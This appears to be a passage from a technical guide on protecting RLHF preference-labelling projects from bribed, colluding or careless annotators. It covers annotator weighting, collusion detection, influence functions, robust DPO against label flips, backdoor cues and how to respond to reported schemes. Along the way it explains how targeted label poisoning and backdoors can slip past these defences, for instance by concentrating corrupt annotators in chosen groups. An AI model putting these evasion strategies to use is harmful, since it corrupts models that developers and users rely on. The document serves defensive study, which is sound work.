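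Extra labels on sensitive subjects cost much less. Two more labels for each of the 1,000 product pairs would add about $3,300, or 2% of the project's pay. If someone had bribed twenty annotators and pairs were assigned at random, single labels would favour the critical answer in 81% of the pairs, compared with 90% without the bribes. Taking the majority of three labels would raise that to about 91%. But a scheme with roughly ninety people would succeed either way, because a majority vote selects whichever answer gets more than half the votes.

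Annotators could also discuss a pair instead of voting on it. The survey cites a procedure in which they give an answer, justify it and then reconsider, and reports 20% better accuracy than majority voting on annotation tasks. However, a saboteur who argues well can change other people's labels, so the buyer should store everyone's first answer before anyone sees a colleague's reasons.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

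Majority voting gives a careful annotator and a random clicker equal weight. Suppose three annotators choose between two options, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two click at random. The majority is right only 70% of the time, so the buyer would do better to use only the careful annotator's label.

To give votes different weights, the buyer has to know who is accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this from the labels alone. They were working on errors in patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their method starts from a provisional answer for each item, usually the majority vote, and repeats two steps:

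1. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
2. Work out how probable each answer is, giving more weight to accurate annotators, and use these probabilities as the new provisional answers.

It stops when the numbers no longer change. In the simplest version, which *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) calls the one-coin model, each annotator has a single accuracy, a. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and mistakes are equally common in both directions, a vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by a/(1 − a). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has the weight

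w = log(a / (1 − a))

An annotator's weight is 2.20 at an accuracy of 0.9, 0.41 at 0.6 and zero at 0.5. One annotator at 0.9 therefore outvotes five at 0.6, whose weights add up to 2.03, but not six.

In an example of this method, three annotators label the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 49 pairs. Annotator 3 disagrees with the other two on 33, annotator 1 does so on nine, and annotator 2 on another nine.

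| Estimate | Majority vote | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of annotators 1 and 2 | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of annotator 3 | 67% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| Majority is right when all three agree | Assumed | Over 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Majority is right when annotator 3 is alone | Assumed | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Majority is right when annotator 1 or 2 is alone | Assumed | 67% | 61% | 60% |

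Majority voting made annotator 3 look better than they were, because their own vote had helped to decide some of the answers. The final answers are the same as the majority's, but the buyer now knows that 82 of them are at least 98% certain and the other 18 are only 60% certain, so those 18 are worth labelling again.

The full method gives each annotator a table of error rates instead of the single accuracy used in the one-coin model. This catches someone who marks every photograph as containing no pedestrian. They may be accurate overall if pedestrians are rare, but their label is the same whether or not one is there, so it gets no weight. The table takes more data to estimate, and *Spectral Methods meet EM* found that the one-coin model works under much milder conditions on the number of items.

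Methods of this type perform fairly well in tests. *RobustFed* (2021) summarises two experimental comparisons on tasks with two possible answers, in which probabilistic models of annotators performed best in most ordinary settings. When some workers were adversarial, these models and neural networks were generally more robust than the alternatives.

### How a patient saboteur earns extra weight

Weighting works very well against crude sabotage. A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because the buyer can reverse their answers. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011), a study of online comment moderation, measures how informative a rater is as (2a − 1)², where a is the rater's accuracy. This gives 0.64 at an accuracy of either 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.04 at 0.6. Among saboteurs who use the same strategy on every item, those who click at random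 therefore do the most damage.

The same weights also help a targeted saboteur. In the example project, an annotator who falsifies only the product pairs and gets everything else right is about 99% accurate, so each of their votes has a weight of 4.60. Two honest colleagues at 90% have a combined weight of 4.39. The saboteur would outvote them on every product pair all three labelled, whereas under majority voting the two colleagues would win whenever both were right, which is 81% of the time. The combined answers would then match the saboteur's on product pairs too, which would raise the saboteur's estimated accuracy further.

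Ghosh and colleagues anticipated people who rate accurately to build up trust before manipulating one item. Their bound on the damage such people can do depends on the number of manipulators multiplied by the largest weight anyone can have, relative to the total informativeness of the honest raters. A buyer can therefore limit the damage by capping the weights. With a cap of 2.20, two honest annotators who are each 90% accurate would again outvote the saboteur. The cap also gives some real experts less weight than their accuracy justifies, so it makes most sense on subjects where someone would gain from a false label.

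The buyer can also estimate each annotator's accuracy separately for each sensitive subject. With three labels on every product pair, each annotator labels about fifteen pairs. If honest annotators are wrong 10% of the time, someone who always favours the product would disagree with both other annotators on about twelve of the fifteen, while an honest annotator would do so on one or two. This works only if saboteurs are rare enough that they seldom label the same pair.

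### Colluders and copied answers

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so it rates annotators who agree with each other as more accurate. Suppose one person runs three accounts and submits the same random answers from each, while two honest annotators, each 90% accurate, label the same pairs. The three accounts always agree, so the method scores them at 100%. The honest annotators match them only half the time and get no weight. Starting the calculation from a better guess would not reliably help, because three perfect annotators are the best fit to these labels under the assumption of independence.

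*Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) warns that a group submitting the same wrong answer could, depending on its size, severely affect methods that have no answer key. Honest people can cause the same problem if they misread an instruction the same way or ask the same chatbot.

Assigning pairs to annotators at random is the cheapest defence. If someone controlled 40 of the 200 accounts, the number the account trader Mugo claimed to control before Outlier blocked his, only about a tenth of the pairs would go to two or more of those accounts, including about 100 of the 1,000 product pairs. If annotators could choose their own pairs, two accounts could outvote the honest label on all 1,000 product pairs by each labelling them all.

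Random assignment also makes copying harder to spot, since any two annotators share only about fifteen pairs in a project with three labels per pair. Two honest annotators who are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time, so they have a 5% chance of agreeing on all fifteen. If all 200 annotators were honest, about a thousand of their 19,900 possible pairings would still look like copies. If every annotator labelled the same 60 pairs, at a cost of about $20,000, the expected number of false matches would fall to about 0.1. The real figure would be higher because honest people tend to make the same mistakes on hard pairs, so a close match should be investigated before anyone is dismissed. The test would miss annotators who agree to lie about one product.

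The other approach is to stop one person from opening many accounts. *AVeCQ* (Damle, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a crowdsourcing system in which a registration authority checks each worker's unique identifier, such as an ID document, and issues a certificate that the worker needs before taking any task. Workers can then use cryptographic proofs to show that their quality score exceeds a threshold without revealing the score or their identity.

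Such a system could reduce the personal data that suppliers hold, but a certificate can't stop its owner from renting out the account. The system also deliberately prevents the buyer from linking one worker's answers across tasks, so a buyer who caught a saboteur in one project could not find that person's labels in earlier ones.

### What theory can guarantee

Computer scientists have proved that a buyer can recover good answers even if some annotators collude. The method of Ghosh and colleagues requires the buyer to know one rater who is right more than half the time, because otherwise the labels are equally consistent with everyone being mostly right and everyone being mostly wrong. Given that rater, the method tolerates a small constant fraction of colluders. The extra errors grow in proportion to the number of colluders divided by the total informativeness of the honest raters.

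Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, describe a method for picking out the best items from raters' quality scores, even when honest raters are a minority. Honest raters roughly agree with one another, so if they make up a share α of the workforce, they form a cluster of at least that size. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. The buyer scores a few random items and keeps the cluster whose scores best match their own.

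The buyer needs its own scores when less than half the workforce is honest. Colluders could copy the honest raters' pattern of scores exactly but attach the scores to different items. Both groups would then be equally consistent, and the buyer couldn't tell from their ratings alone which one was honest. A few expert labels can be enough to identify the honest group. Suppose two equal groups of annotators give opposite answers, and the buyer's expert, who is right 90% of the time, labels ten of the items. The expert has a 99.8% chance of agreeing with the honest group on at least six of them.

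The guarantee is much weaker against an attack on one subject, because it covers the average quality of the chosen items. Ignoring logarithms, the number of ratings each worker must give grows as

1 / (βα³ε⁴)

where β is the share of items the buyer wants to keep and ε is the loss of quality the buyer will tolerate. The number the buyer must give grows as 1/(βε²). The product pairs make up 1% of the example project, so a tolerance of 5% could hide falsification of all of them. Reducing the tolerance to 0.5% would multiply each worker's ratings by 10,000 and the buyer's by 100. It is far cheaper to have experts check the sensitive subject directly.

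*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) tries to identify adversaries from the answers alone. For a task with two possible answers, it assumes more than four honest annotators whose mistakes are independent and who do better than chance. It also assumes that adversaries see the items but not the honest annotators' answers. Annotators who share answers in a private group would break that assumption.

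Attackers do better when they know the combining rule. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on methods that combine numerical ratings and give more weight to workers whose ratings are close to the weighted average. With 10% of workers malicious, carefully chosen ratings greatly increased the errors. The strongest version of the attack also requires seeing every honest rating, which is realistic for public weather reports but not for a labelling project with restricted access.

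One of the team's two defences splits the people who rated an item into groups, averages each group's ratings and takes the median of the averages, so a malicious rater can spoil only one group. For example, if four people rate a pair +1 on a scale from −3 to 3 and a malicious rater gives it −3, the average of all five ratings drops to 0.2 but their median remains 1. The other defence estimates each worker's influence on the result and removes suspicious workers before combining the ratings. Both defences reduced the errors substantially, but one of the datasets had ten ratings per item, and three ratings would leave little to divide into groups.

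### Paying annotators for agreeing with one another

A buyer without an answer key can pay each annotator a bonus for matching a colleague who labelled the same pair. The simplest version pays a fixed amount per match, which penalises minority opinions. Suppose 80% of labels favour the more cautious of two answers. An annotator who prefers the bolder one might expect a random colleague to agree only 40% of the time. With a $1 bonus, an honest label would earn $0.40 on average and a dishonest one $0.60.

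Paying more for rarer answers can fix this. If a match pays $1 divided by the answer's share of all labels, a match on the bold answer pays $5 and one on the cautious answer pays $1.25. The annotator who prefers the bold answer now expects $2.00 for answering honestly and $0.75 for lying. Someone who prefers the cautious answer expects colleagues to agree 85% of the time, and so expects $1.06 for answering honestly and $0.75 for lying. The scheme works because people's own opinions affect what they expect others to think.

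*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) states the general condition. For an annotator who prefers answer A,

Σ Pr(n | A) × [τ(A, n) − τ(B, n)] ≥ Λ

Here n is the number of other annotators who report A, Pr(n | A) is how likely the annotator thinks each value of n is, τ is the payment for a given report, and Λ is the margin by which an honest report must pay more than a dishonest one. A matching condition applies to annotators who prefer B. To resist collusion, the payments must satisfy both conditions no matter how many coordinated votes colluders add to n.

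No payment scheme can do this once more than half the annotators collude, because the colluders can offset any set of honest reports with their own. The paper finds that resistance comes "almost for free" if fewer than a third collude. The harder problem for a buyer is how much more honesty must pay than lying. To offset a bribe of $200 a label, the difference must be at least $200, but a label in the example project pays $1.67. Peer bonuses can therefore discourage guessing but do little to stop bribery.

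*A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tries to make a different kind of collusion unprofitable, in which good workers recruit worse ones to do their tasks, much like renting out an account. Workers report the quality of their own work, and the buyer sets pay and the number of tasks so that neither lying nor recruiting pays better than honesty. In simulations, adding workers didn't always benefit the buyer, since more workers had more chances to collude and the buyer had to pay more to prevent it. The scheme assumes that workers respond only to the buyer's payments, which may not hold if a briber is also paying them.

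### Honest disagreement

All these methods become harder to justify when honest people have different preferences. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing the causes of noise, such as slips and unclear instructions, but recording the disagreements that arise when a task draws on people's beliefs and experience. Most preference projects contain both noise and real disagreement, sometimes in the same pair of responses.

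Dawid and Skene's method treats a minority opinion as an error. Suppose a group of annotators disagrees with the majority on political pairs, which make up 30% of a project, and is 90% accurate on everything else. If the group matches the majority on only a tenth of the political pairs, its estimated accuracy is 66%, and each vote gets a log-odds weight of 0.66 instead of the 2.20 it would get at 90% accuracy. The group would then also lose most of its influence on factual questions, where its members are as accurate as anyone.

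Filters that remove unusual annotators have the same flaw. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several and found that most spammers' labels resembled those of good annotators. The spammers that the filters could reliably identify tended to follow a fixed pattern. Under most methods, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers any more accurately, so the filters worked best when they removed very few people.

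Filtering out annotators can also change the overall verdict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels used in RLHF don't reflect any real preference. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest did. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether the prompt was harmful.

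The finding shows how much a filter matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model. People who rate almost everything as very harmful rarely contradict themselves, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Someone who wanted a stricter model could propose the filter as a neutral quality check. The developer should therefore compare verdicts before and after applying any filter, and record who approved it.

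Checking that annotators are consistent does not protect against sabotage either, because a saboteur with a fixed aim labels very consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss people who consistently apply an unusual reading of the instructions, and a bribed annotator's labels would look much the same.

### Keeping minority views without admitting sabotage

One solution is to estimate accuracy within groups of annotators. *NUTMEG* (2025) does this by allowing each group its own true answer. In tests with known answers, it usually recovered both groups' answers, even though the minority had supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. It was less accurate on the minority's answers. Its estimates of individual annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, and were about as good for the minority as for the majority. When too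 few minority annotators saw an item, it could not distinguish disagreement from spam.

The buyer should define the groups before labelling starts, using facts it can check, such as country or profession. If it instead looks for groups in the finished labels, a team of colluders will look like a community with its own opinion. Each group also needs enough members that no single member can decide its view. With five labels from a group on each sensitive pair, one saboteur can change the group's majority only if the others split two against two.

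Projects should estimate annotators' general accuracy from gold questions and other clear-cut items. Someone who is right about drug doses and court cases has shown that they read carefully, so their opinion on a contested pair should count as much as anyone else's. This protects honest dissenters, but a patient saboteur would pass the same test.

To tell the two apart, the buyer can change a detail that should not matter to an honest annotator. For example, it could take ten of the pairs on which an annotator favoured the product, replace the brand with an invented one, and give them to the same annotator some days later, mixed with other work. Someone who dislikes alarmist answers would still choose the milder one, apart from a few slips. Someone paid to promote the brand would have no reason to, and would probably switch to the critical answer on about nine of the ten. If honest annotators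 are 90% accurate each time, they would switch on six or more only about 0.4% of the time.

Labelling ten pairs twice costs about $33 in pay for each annotator tested. The result is only a reason to ask questions, because an honest annotator may know something about the real brand that doesn't apply to the invented one.

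## Finding corrupted labels and repairing the damage

Some false labels will get past gold questions and majority votes, either because no gold question covered their subject or because enough annotators agreed on them. After delivery, the developer can search the data for signs of corruption, choose a training method that limits the effect of false labels, and test the finished model. It should also decide in advance what to do if someone reports a scheme after training has begun.

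### Comparing annotators and reviewers

Random assignment makes annotators easy to compare because everyone receives a similar mix of pairs. Suppose honest annotators in the example project choose the longer answer half the time. With 500 labels each, their shares would typically differ from 50% by about 2.2 percentage points by chance. If the developer flags everyone outside 42% to 58%, it has about an 82% chance of catching someone who chooses the longer answer 60% of the time. It would wrongly flag an honest annotator in about one project in fifteen. Real annotators also differ in taste, so the developer should widen the range to fit the spread it observes.

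An annotator who falsifies only the product pairs won't stand out in the overall shares, and five pairs per person are too few to compare annotators on that subject alone. Grouping the labels by reviewer gives larger samples, since each of the ten reviewers is responsible for about 100 product pairs. If the honest share for the critical answer is 90%, chance would move a reviewer's share by about three percentage points. A reviewer who overruled 40 critical labels would have a share of 50%, and one who overruled ten would still be more than three standard errors below the others. The same comparison works for sites, recruitment dates and versions of the instructions.

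Searching many subjects produces false alarms. Checking 200 annotators on 50 subjects makes 10,000 comparisons, so a threshold that honest work crosses once in a thousand comparisons would flag about ten honest results. A flag is therefore a reason to relabel some pairs before anyone accuses the annotator.

Timing records cost nothing extra to check. At 250 words a minute, two 300-word answers take about two and a half minutes to read, so someone who regularly submits labels after 20 seconds cannot be reading both. A longer time doesn't prove that the annotator read them, since someone who uses a chatbot can leave the page open for five minutes. Variation in labelling time is harder to fake than the average time. Careful annotators probably spend longer on close pairs than on obvious ones, while someone who guesses has no reason to.

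Where annotators write answers or justifications, software can search for near-copies across accounts. Short phrases such as "A is more accurate" will match by chance, but several long passages shared by the same two accounts suggest that one person runs both, that both use the same chatbot, or that one annotator is copying the other.

### Labels that contradict a model's prediction

A developer can also train a reward model on the labels of most annotators and use it to predict the labels of the rest. In the example project, the developer could split the 200 people into ten groups, train on nine and check the tenth, then repeat until it has checked everyone. Splitting by person keeps each annotator's labels out of the training data for the model used to check them.

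A single disagreement between a reward model and a label is weak evidence that the label is corrupt. The reward models in *Best-of-Venom* agreed with about 73% of clean labels, and at that rate a model would contradict 27,000 labels in the example project even if all of them were honest. Each annotator's total is more informative. An honest annotator would have about 135 contradicted labels out of 500, give or take ten, while someone who reversed a fifth of their labels would have about 181. A threshold of 165 would catch that person 93% of the time and an annotator who reversed a tenth about a quarter of the time, while rarely flagging anyone honest. These figures assume that honest annotators share the same tastes, so the test would be less accurate in practice.

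The method fails if a large group corrupts labels on the same subject, because the model then learns the false preference from the other members of the group.

### Influence estimates

A contradicted label may have little effect on the model. Influence estimates measure the effect directly. They approximate how much a chosen output would change if one training item counted for slightly more or less, without retraining the model. The usual formula is

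I(d) = −∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient from training item d, which describes how that item changes the model. H measures how strongly the whole dataset resists such changes, and ∇L describes how the error on a small set of trusted labels varies as the model changes. A positive result means that the item increases the error on the trusted labels.

For example, 100 similar pairs might have 90 labels for A and ten for B. The reward model can represent these preferences with one number, A's lead in score, which settles at 2.20 and gives A a probability of 0.9. H is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and ∇L is −0.1 for an expert's trusted label favouring A. A label for B has a gradient of 0.9, so its influence is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.09 = 1.0. A label for A has an influence of −0.11.

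Removing one label out of 100 reduces its weight by a hundredth, so the formula predicts that removing a label for B will cut the error on the expert's pair by 0.010. Refitting the model without that label cuts the error from 0.1054 to 0.0953, a drop of 0.0101. Adding up the influences of one annotator's labels estimates the effect of removing them all. If someone supplied five of the ten labels for B, the predicted cut is 0.050 and the actual cut is 0.051. The estimate gets worse as more labels are removed, and in a large neural network even the estimate for a single label is approximate.

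All ten labels for B have the same influence whether the annotators honestly disagreed with the majority or were bribed, so an influence estimate can show how much each label affects the model but not why someone chose it.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested the method on 15,000 preference pairs with a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favour flattering ones. They measured detection by the chance that a flipped label scored higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. Influence estimates reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Other methods that scored each label, including ones based on the reward model's confidence, reached about 0.6.

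Their survey of real labels is more persuasive, because nobody had planted the errors. Human judges examined the 100 labels in a public dataset that the method rated most harmful, and found 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 unclear. Among 100 labels picked at random, 13 were wrong. The labels the method flagged were wrong several times as often as random ones, but a developer who deleted them all would also delete many correct labels.

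Rare errors are harder to isolate. If the scores of clean and false labels follow bell curves of equal width and the detection figure is 0.80, a threshold that wrongly flags one clean label in ten catches about 46% of the false ones. With 400 false labels among the 100,000 in the example project, fewer than 2% of the flagged labels would be false. If the developer screened only the 1,000 product pairs, about three quarters of the flagged labels would be false.

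The trusted labels determine what the method can find. Min and colleagues detected a bias towards length with 50 examples of concise, helpful answers. When they took the trusted labels from a different dataset, the detection figure fell to 0.62. A developer whose experts never label pairs about medicines will therefore learn little about corrupted medicine labels.

Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle. For 100,000 pairs, the size of the example project, Min and colleagues needed 11.1 hours to prepare compressed gradients and 92 seconds to compute the influences. Once the gradients are stored, testing another subject takes seconds of computing, plus the time experts need to write the trusted labels.

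The method also works on images. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, flipped 20% of the labels for one class of medical images and found that the mislabelled images consistently had higher influence scores. Classifying images usually involves less legitimate disagreement than ranking answers, so this result was probably easier to achieve than the one for language.

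### Removing suspicious pairs

Some methods look inside the reward model for the features that drive its scores. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, most of them inactive at any moment. They kept 32 features that differed between preferred and rejected answers and that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety, including one that was active on discriminatory or explicit content. They scored each pair by how much safer the preferred answer was on these features and removed the lowest-scoring pairs.

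Removing 4% of the pairs raised the score on RewardBench's safety section, a standard test of reward models, from 92.30 to 94.20 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 94.86 to 96.46 for a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing 10% helped less. The gains are modest, since removing pairs at random gave the smaller model scores between 91.22 and 92.97. Shi and colleagues measured the finished reward models, so their scores don't show how many of the removed pairs had wrong labels or how many planted flips the filter would catch.

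The filter could also remove honest labels from people who disagree about what is safe. It relies on a reward model trained on the same data and on GPT-4o's safety judgments, so it is not well suited to contested subjects or datasets with widespread corruption.

Consensus filters discount feedback that conflicts with what most sources support. Shi and colleagues cite one example, COBRA, a framework for handling malicious RLHF feedback that Haider, Rahman and colleagues published in 2025. Like majority voting, a consensus filter fails once most of the labels on a subject are false, and it would then remove the honest ones.

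### Training that tolerates false labels

Developers can also keep doubtful labels and reduce their effect during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* treats false labels as rare outliers. In effect, it gives each label its own correction, δ, which is added to the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses in the usual formula. Training adds a penalty of λ for each unit of correction, so the model uses a correction only when a label strongly contradicts it. This limits the influence of any single label to λ. The method adds negligible computation.

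Suppose λ is 0.5 and one label in ten on similar pairs is false. In ordinary training, A's lead settles at 2.2. With the limit it rises to 2.8, much closer to the strong preference that unanimous labels would support. But the limit also reduces the influence of honest labellers who are in the minority. If people really prefer A by 60 to 40, the lead rises from 0.41 to 0.69, so the model learns a preference of 67 to 33. The limit also can't correct the model's preferences on a subject where most of the labels are false.

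*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives priority to labels with high consensus, so it needs several labels per pair. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that training reward models collaboratively raised RewardBench scores by up to 9.94 points when 40% of the labels were wrong. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2025) gives a method with mathematical guarantees. It estimates a range of plausible reward models and trains the system to do well under the pessimistic ones.

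### DPO designed for flipped labels

Methods designed for random errors can fail badly when an attacker chooses which labels to corrupt. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use their earlier result on the gradient shift that a flipped label causes in simple models. The size of this shift doesn't depend on which answer won, so the developer can calculate it for every pair before training, and an attacker can't change it by flipping the label.

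Their simplest defence removes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts, where K is the developer's upper limit on the number of flipped labels. If s is the largest shift among the pairs that remain and N is the number of pairs, then the surviving false labels can move the average gradient by at most

K × s / (N − K)

Removing good pairs also shifts the gradient, a drawback even when no labels are corrupted. A gentler version keeps the high-impact pairs but gives them less weight. Either version can add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

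The main experiments used 160,000 pairs from Reddit and flipped the labels on 30% of them. Yang and colleagues describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table gives the distance from a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, averaged over 5,000 prompts, so lower is better.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Flips chosen to reach a target |
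|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Removing high-impact pairs | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with the penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removing pairs, with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Older correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The older correction is the best defence against random flips and by far the worst against the targeted attack. Removing high-impact pairs almost neutralises the attack that flips those pairs. Against the targeted attack, however, it does worse than having no defence, because the removed pairs included only 42% of the flipped labels. The penalty gives the most even protection, but it produces a model that differs from the clean one even when no labels have been flipped.

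The zero for removing pairs in the clean column applies when the developer correctly sets K to zero. When the developer wrongly assumed that 30% of clean labels were false, removal produced a distance of 0.018 and the gentler version 0.007.

These defences look much less useful at the attack rates a labelling buyer is likely to face. On three datasets with 6,000 training pairs each, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO at attack rates of 20% and 30%, but at 5% all of them were further from the clean model than ordinary DPO. The scheme to reverse the product preference needs an attack rate of only about 0.4%. The distance is also an average over many subjects, so a defence could score well while leaving one product's reviews corrupted.

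The guarantees hold for models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features, provided the developer does not underestimate K. In a small test with a simple neural network on top of such features, combining removal with the penalty cut the distance under a 30% attack from 0.213 to 0.115. None of these experiments involved fine-tuning a whole language model.

### Splitting annotators among several models

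Partitioning the annotators limits each one's influence. The developer could divide the 200 annotators into 20 groups of ten, train a separate reward model on each group's 5,000 pairs, and have the models vote on which of two answers is better. Each annotator's labels would affect only one model, so one corrupt annotator could change at most one vote.

The margin of the vote sets a minimum number of annotators an attacker must corrupt to reverse each comparison. If a models prefer one answer and b prefer the other, the attacker has to change more than (a − b)/2 votes. When all twenty models agree, reversing the result takes at least eleven corrupt annotators, and producing a tie takes at least ten. With a split of 17 to 3, reversing it takes at least eight. The bound holds whatever the corrupt annotators write and whichever pairs they choose, so it covers backdoors too.

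Partitioning assumes that the groups are separate. Someone with 40 accounts, the number Mugo claimed, would probably have one in most of the 20 groups and could affect a majority of the models. Accounts that share a device or a digital wallet should go into the same group, and so should all the annotators under one reviewer. Partitioning doesn't protect against an edit to the instructions, because the edit affects every group.

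Relying on a worst-case bound can also lead a defender to overlook an easier attack. Reversing the product preference in one model takes about five of its ten annotators. An attacker who knew the groups could corrupt five people in each of eleven groups. That is 55 people, compared with the roughly ninety needed when all the labels train one model. In the same way, a party can win an election with fewer votes if its voters are concentrated in the right districts. The defence is to keep the grouping secret.

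Twenty reward models can vote on a pair of answers, but twenty chatbots will rarely write the same answer, so a majority vote among them won't usually work. A developer could instead use the voting reward models to train one chatbot with RLHF. The bound would then cover each comparison made during training, but not the chatbot's final behaviour. Min and colleagues, Shi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues all trained on pooled labels, so their results don't show how much partitioning would reduce accuracy. The loss could be large on narrow subjects, since splitting the 50 medicine pairs among twenty models would give each model two or three.

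### Testing the trained model

General quality scores can stay high while a model gets much worse on one subject. When Shi and colleagues used safety scores to choose which 0.5% of labels to flip, the smaller reward model's safety score fell from 92.30 to 83.11, while its score on ordinary chat went from 89.39 to 89.11. At 5%, the safety score fell to 71.76 and the chat score was slightly higher than before, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the problem.

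Tests should therefore cover each subject on which someone would gain by changing the model's answers, and compare the new model with an earlier one. Suppose the earlier model recommends the product in 10% of its answers. With 200 prompts for each model, the developer has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. Replacing the brand with an invented one in the same prompts can show whether the change is specific to the brand or part of a general shift toward milder answers.

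If a test reveals a shift, the developer can measure one annotator's contribution directly by retraining without that person's labels. The result is hard to interpret because each annotator supplies only 0.5% of the data, and two training runs on the same data can differ by more than one person's effect. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, removing random pairs moved safety scores by up to about a point and chat scores by as much as 3.6 points. The developer would need to repeat each run several times, which would be too expensive for all 200 annotators. It is more practical to rank the annotators by influence first, then retrain without the few at the top, individually and as a group.

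A backdoor can escape all of these tests because the model answers like a clean one unless the prompt contains the cue. Guessing the cue is rarely practical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and a million test prompts with a different phrase in each would cover 0.04% of them.

The training data is a better place to look for the cue, because it has to appear there often enough for the model to learn it. The developer can search for phrases that occur mainly in one annotator's prompts, or that keep appearing in pairs whose labels contradict the model's prediction. This works less well when the cue is made of common words. If the search finds nothing, the developer can rule out obvious cues but can't conclude that the model is safe.

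### When someone reports a problem

Suppose the supplier discovers that eight accounts in the example project received their pay through one digital wallet. The reward model is already trained, and the language model is partway through RLHF. The developer should pause the run and stop assigning work to the accounts. It should also copy the provenance record and check its hashes before anyone edits the record.

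The record shows which 4,000 labels came from these accounts and which of those a reviewer later changed. Nobody should delete the suspect labels, because the investigation and the annotators' defence both depend on them.

Experts then relabel a random 400 of the 4,000 suspect pairs and a random 400 of the other 96,000, without knowing which are suspect or seeing the original labels. At five minutes a pair and $50 an hour, this takes about 67 hours and costs about $3,300. The second sample shows how often experts disagree with annotators who are not under suspicion, which gives a baseline for interpreting the disagreement rate in the first.

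Say the experts disagree with 13% of the comparison labels and 28% of the suspect ones. If a false label is the reverse of the honest one, the share of false labels is

q = (d₁ − d₀) / (1 − 2d₀)

where d₁ is the disagreement rate among suspect labels and d₀ is the rate in the comparison sample. This gives 0.15 / 0.74, or about 20%. The 95% interval runs from about 13% to 28%, which means between roughly 500 and 1,100 false labels out of 4,000. Samples of 100 would have given an interval from 5% to 35%. The same 20% would also result if about 40% of the labels were random clicks, because half of those match the honest choice by accident.

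The developer should write its decision rule before it sees these results, so that the cost of retraining doesn't affect how it reads them. For the example project, the rule could be:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The interval for the false share includes zero | Keep the labels for now, and investigate the accounts by video call |
| The whole interval is above zero | Withhold all 4,000 labels and have other annotators replace them |
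| Removing the labels moves the preferred answer's share on any sensitive subject by more than five points | Retrain the reward model, and compare its rankings with the old one's |
| The new reward model ranks answers differently on that subject, or the language model fails a test there | Retrain the language model |
| The accounts could write prompts or answers | Retrain both, whatever the tests show |

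Here the interval is above zero, so the developer withholds the labels. Replacing them costs about $6,700 in pay, which the supplier should cover if the contract makes it responsible for faulty labels. Under random assignment, the eight accounts would have labelled about 40 of the 1,000 product pairs. Even if they falsified every label that should have favoured the critical answer, removing their labels would raise that answer's share only from 86% to 90%, so the results for this product alone would not trigger retraining.

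False labels in a small subject could be enough for the rule to require a new reward model. If one of the accounts belonged to the specialist team of four that labelled the 50 medicine pairs, it would hold about twelve of them. Falsifying the seven or so that favoured the cautious answer would cut that answer's share from 60% to 46%, and removing the account's labels would restore it to about 60%, so the rule would apply. Retraining the reward model first is sensible because it usually takes much less computation than repeating RLHF. Min and colleagues trained theirs on a single graphics card. A developer that uses DPO has no reward model and has to retrain the language model itself.

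The last row of the rule is strict because tests cannot rule out a backdoor. The annotators in the example only rank answers, so that row would not apply to them.

### Telling clients and hearing the annotators

Developers should warn customers once they have evidence that a model in use gave altered answers on a subject where people rely on it. If the model fails a test on medicines, for example, they should send the warning without waiting to establish who was responsible. If the suspected corruption affected only an unreleased model, they may not need to notify the public.

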